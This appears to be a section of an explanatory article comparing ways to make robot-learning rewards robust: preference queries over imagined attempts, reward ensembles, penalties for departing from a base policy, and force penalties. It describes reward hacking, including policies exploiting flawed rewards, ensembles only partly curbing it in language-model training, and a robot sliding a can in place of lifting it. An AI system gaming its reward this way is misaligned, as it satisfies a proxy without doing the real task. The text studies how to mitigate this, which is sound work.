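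This safeguard addresses rewards that train the robot poorly at a given stage. It can't detect a wrong success measure, because every comparison between rewards uses that measure. If the measure counted a cabinet as open too early, the method would select whichever reward most reliably trained the robot to reach that point.

### Asking about imagined attempts

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoid training runs. Two language models, one acting as the person who wants the task done and the other as a facilitator, first agree on a few measurable features and a likely range for each. A program then creates imagined attempts by drawing random values from those ranges, picks the pair whose ranking varies most across the plausible rewards, and asks which is better. The two attempts differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to compare.

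In the cube task, one imagined attempt might hold the cube at the marker for 3 seconds with 40 jerks, and another for 2 seconds with 10 jerks. If the designer prefers the shorter hold, the reward for an extra second must be smaller than the penalty for 30 jerks. Each further answer from the designer narrows the range of possible weights, and the method solves for weights that fit all the answers.

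The researchers had a language model answer the questions using a realistic description of the goal, then computed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient of the resulting reward. On an insulin-dosing task, the reward scored 0.85, compared with 0.27 for one that a model wrote directly from the same description. For a second version of the goal, the scores were 0.89 and 0.79. On one of the traffic goals, the method did worse than writing the reward directly. A separate test with answers computed from the true reward used 1,000 or 2,000 comparisons, which would be a lot for a person to answer.

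The method mainly corrects the weights given to features already proposed. If nobody proposes contact force as a feature, comparisons cannot show that force matters. Some imagined attempts are also physically impossible, and the paper does not establish whether people can judge them sensibly.

The researchers also judged the rewards only by how they ranked existing attempts, because training policies in these simulators takes a lot of computation. If there are no ties, a coefficient of 0.85 means that 7.5 per cent of pairs of attempts are in the wrong order. A policy trained on the reward could learn the behaviour that the reward overrates in those pairs.

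### Combining several rewards

Another approach is to assume the reward is wrong and limit the damage. A *reward ensemble* scores each behaviour with several rewards and takes the lowest score, or subtracts a penalty when the scores disagree. A behaviour that exploits a flaw in one reward then gains little if the others don't share the flaw.

The evidence comes mainly from training language models, not robots. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) concludes that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because all the members can make the same mistake on unfamiliar outputs. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* reports a test in which an ensemble raised the true reward only slightly above the starting policy's.

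The same weakness applies to robot rewards written by one language model. If the description never mentions the cube's two-second hold, three rewards written from it may all omit the hold, and so will their minimum. Also, if one reward runs from 0 to 1 and the other two from 0 to 100, the lowest score nearly always comes from the first, so the ensemble is in effect that single reward.

### Staying close to a known policy

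Laidlaw's method penalises a policy for departing from a base policy that already behaves acceptably. The *Robust Optimization* paper instead trains for the worst true reward that has a given correlation $r$ with the written one. If the written reward improves by $g$ standard deviations, the true reward improves by at least

$$r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

standard deviations, where $\chi^2$ again measures the departure from the base policy. With $r = 0.8$, $g = 1$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, the guaranteed gain is 0.8, compared with 0.5 under Laidlaw's formula. With $\chi^2 = 4$, both formulas give about −0.25, so the refinement helps most when the policy has hardly moved.

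In practice, a neural network has to estimate how far the policy departs from the base policy. The paper found that Laidlaw's original code trained this network too little, so the policy still reached situations that the base policy never visits, though more training reduced this. The designer also has to guess the correlation, and the researchers settled on values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin dosing. Their test environments contained no robot arms or legged robots.

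The penalty discourages behaviour that is new, so even a perfect penalty would not correct a fault that is already common in the base policy. In Luo's drawer experiment, the base policy opened the wrong drawer almost as often as it succeeded. If the video model scores both outcomes equally, their ratio stays the same however strong the penalty is. A stronger penalty would slow the growth of wrong-drawer failures, but it would slow the growth of successes equally.

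### Penalties on force and effort

Designers can also add physical penalties, for example on torque, sudden movement or hard contact. The clearest evidence in robotics comes from Prism-GRPO, in which a small bonus for avoiding hard contact was associated with fewer shoved pots in simulation.

The penalty's weight is again hard to set. Suppose scratching an itch earns 10 points per step and the penalty for force is 1 point per kilonewton. Pressing with 3 kN then loses only 3 points, so the arm still gains by pressing that hard. Too large a penalty stops the robot from working. In the cube task, lifting and holding returns 675 points and resting the gripper against the cube returns 250, so if lifting adds more than 425 points in effort penalties, the arm does better by leaving the cube on the table. A termination rule with a force limit deters excessive force if ending the episode loses enough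 future reward, but an unskilled policy may then learn to avoid contact altogether.

Physical penalties are useful because people rarely mention force in an instruction, and a simulator can measure it. But they don't make the robot follow the instruction itself. An arm told to pick up the can would incur almost no penalty if it slid the can slowly to the pot instead.
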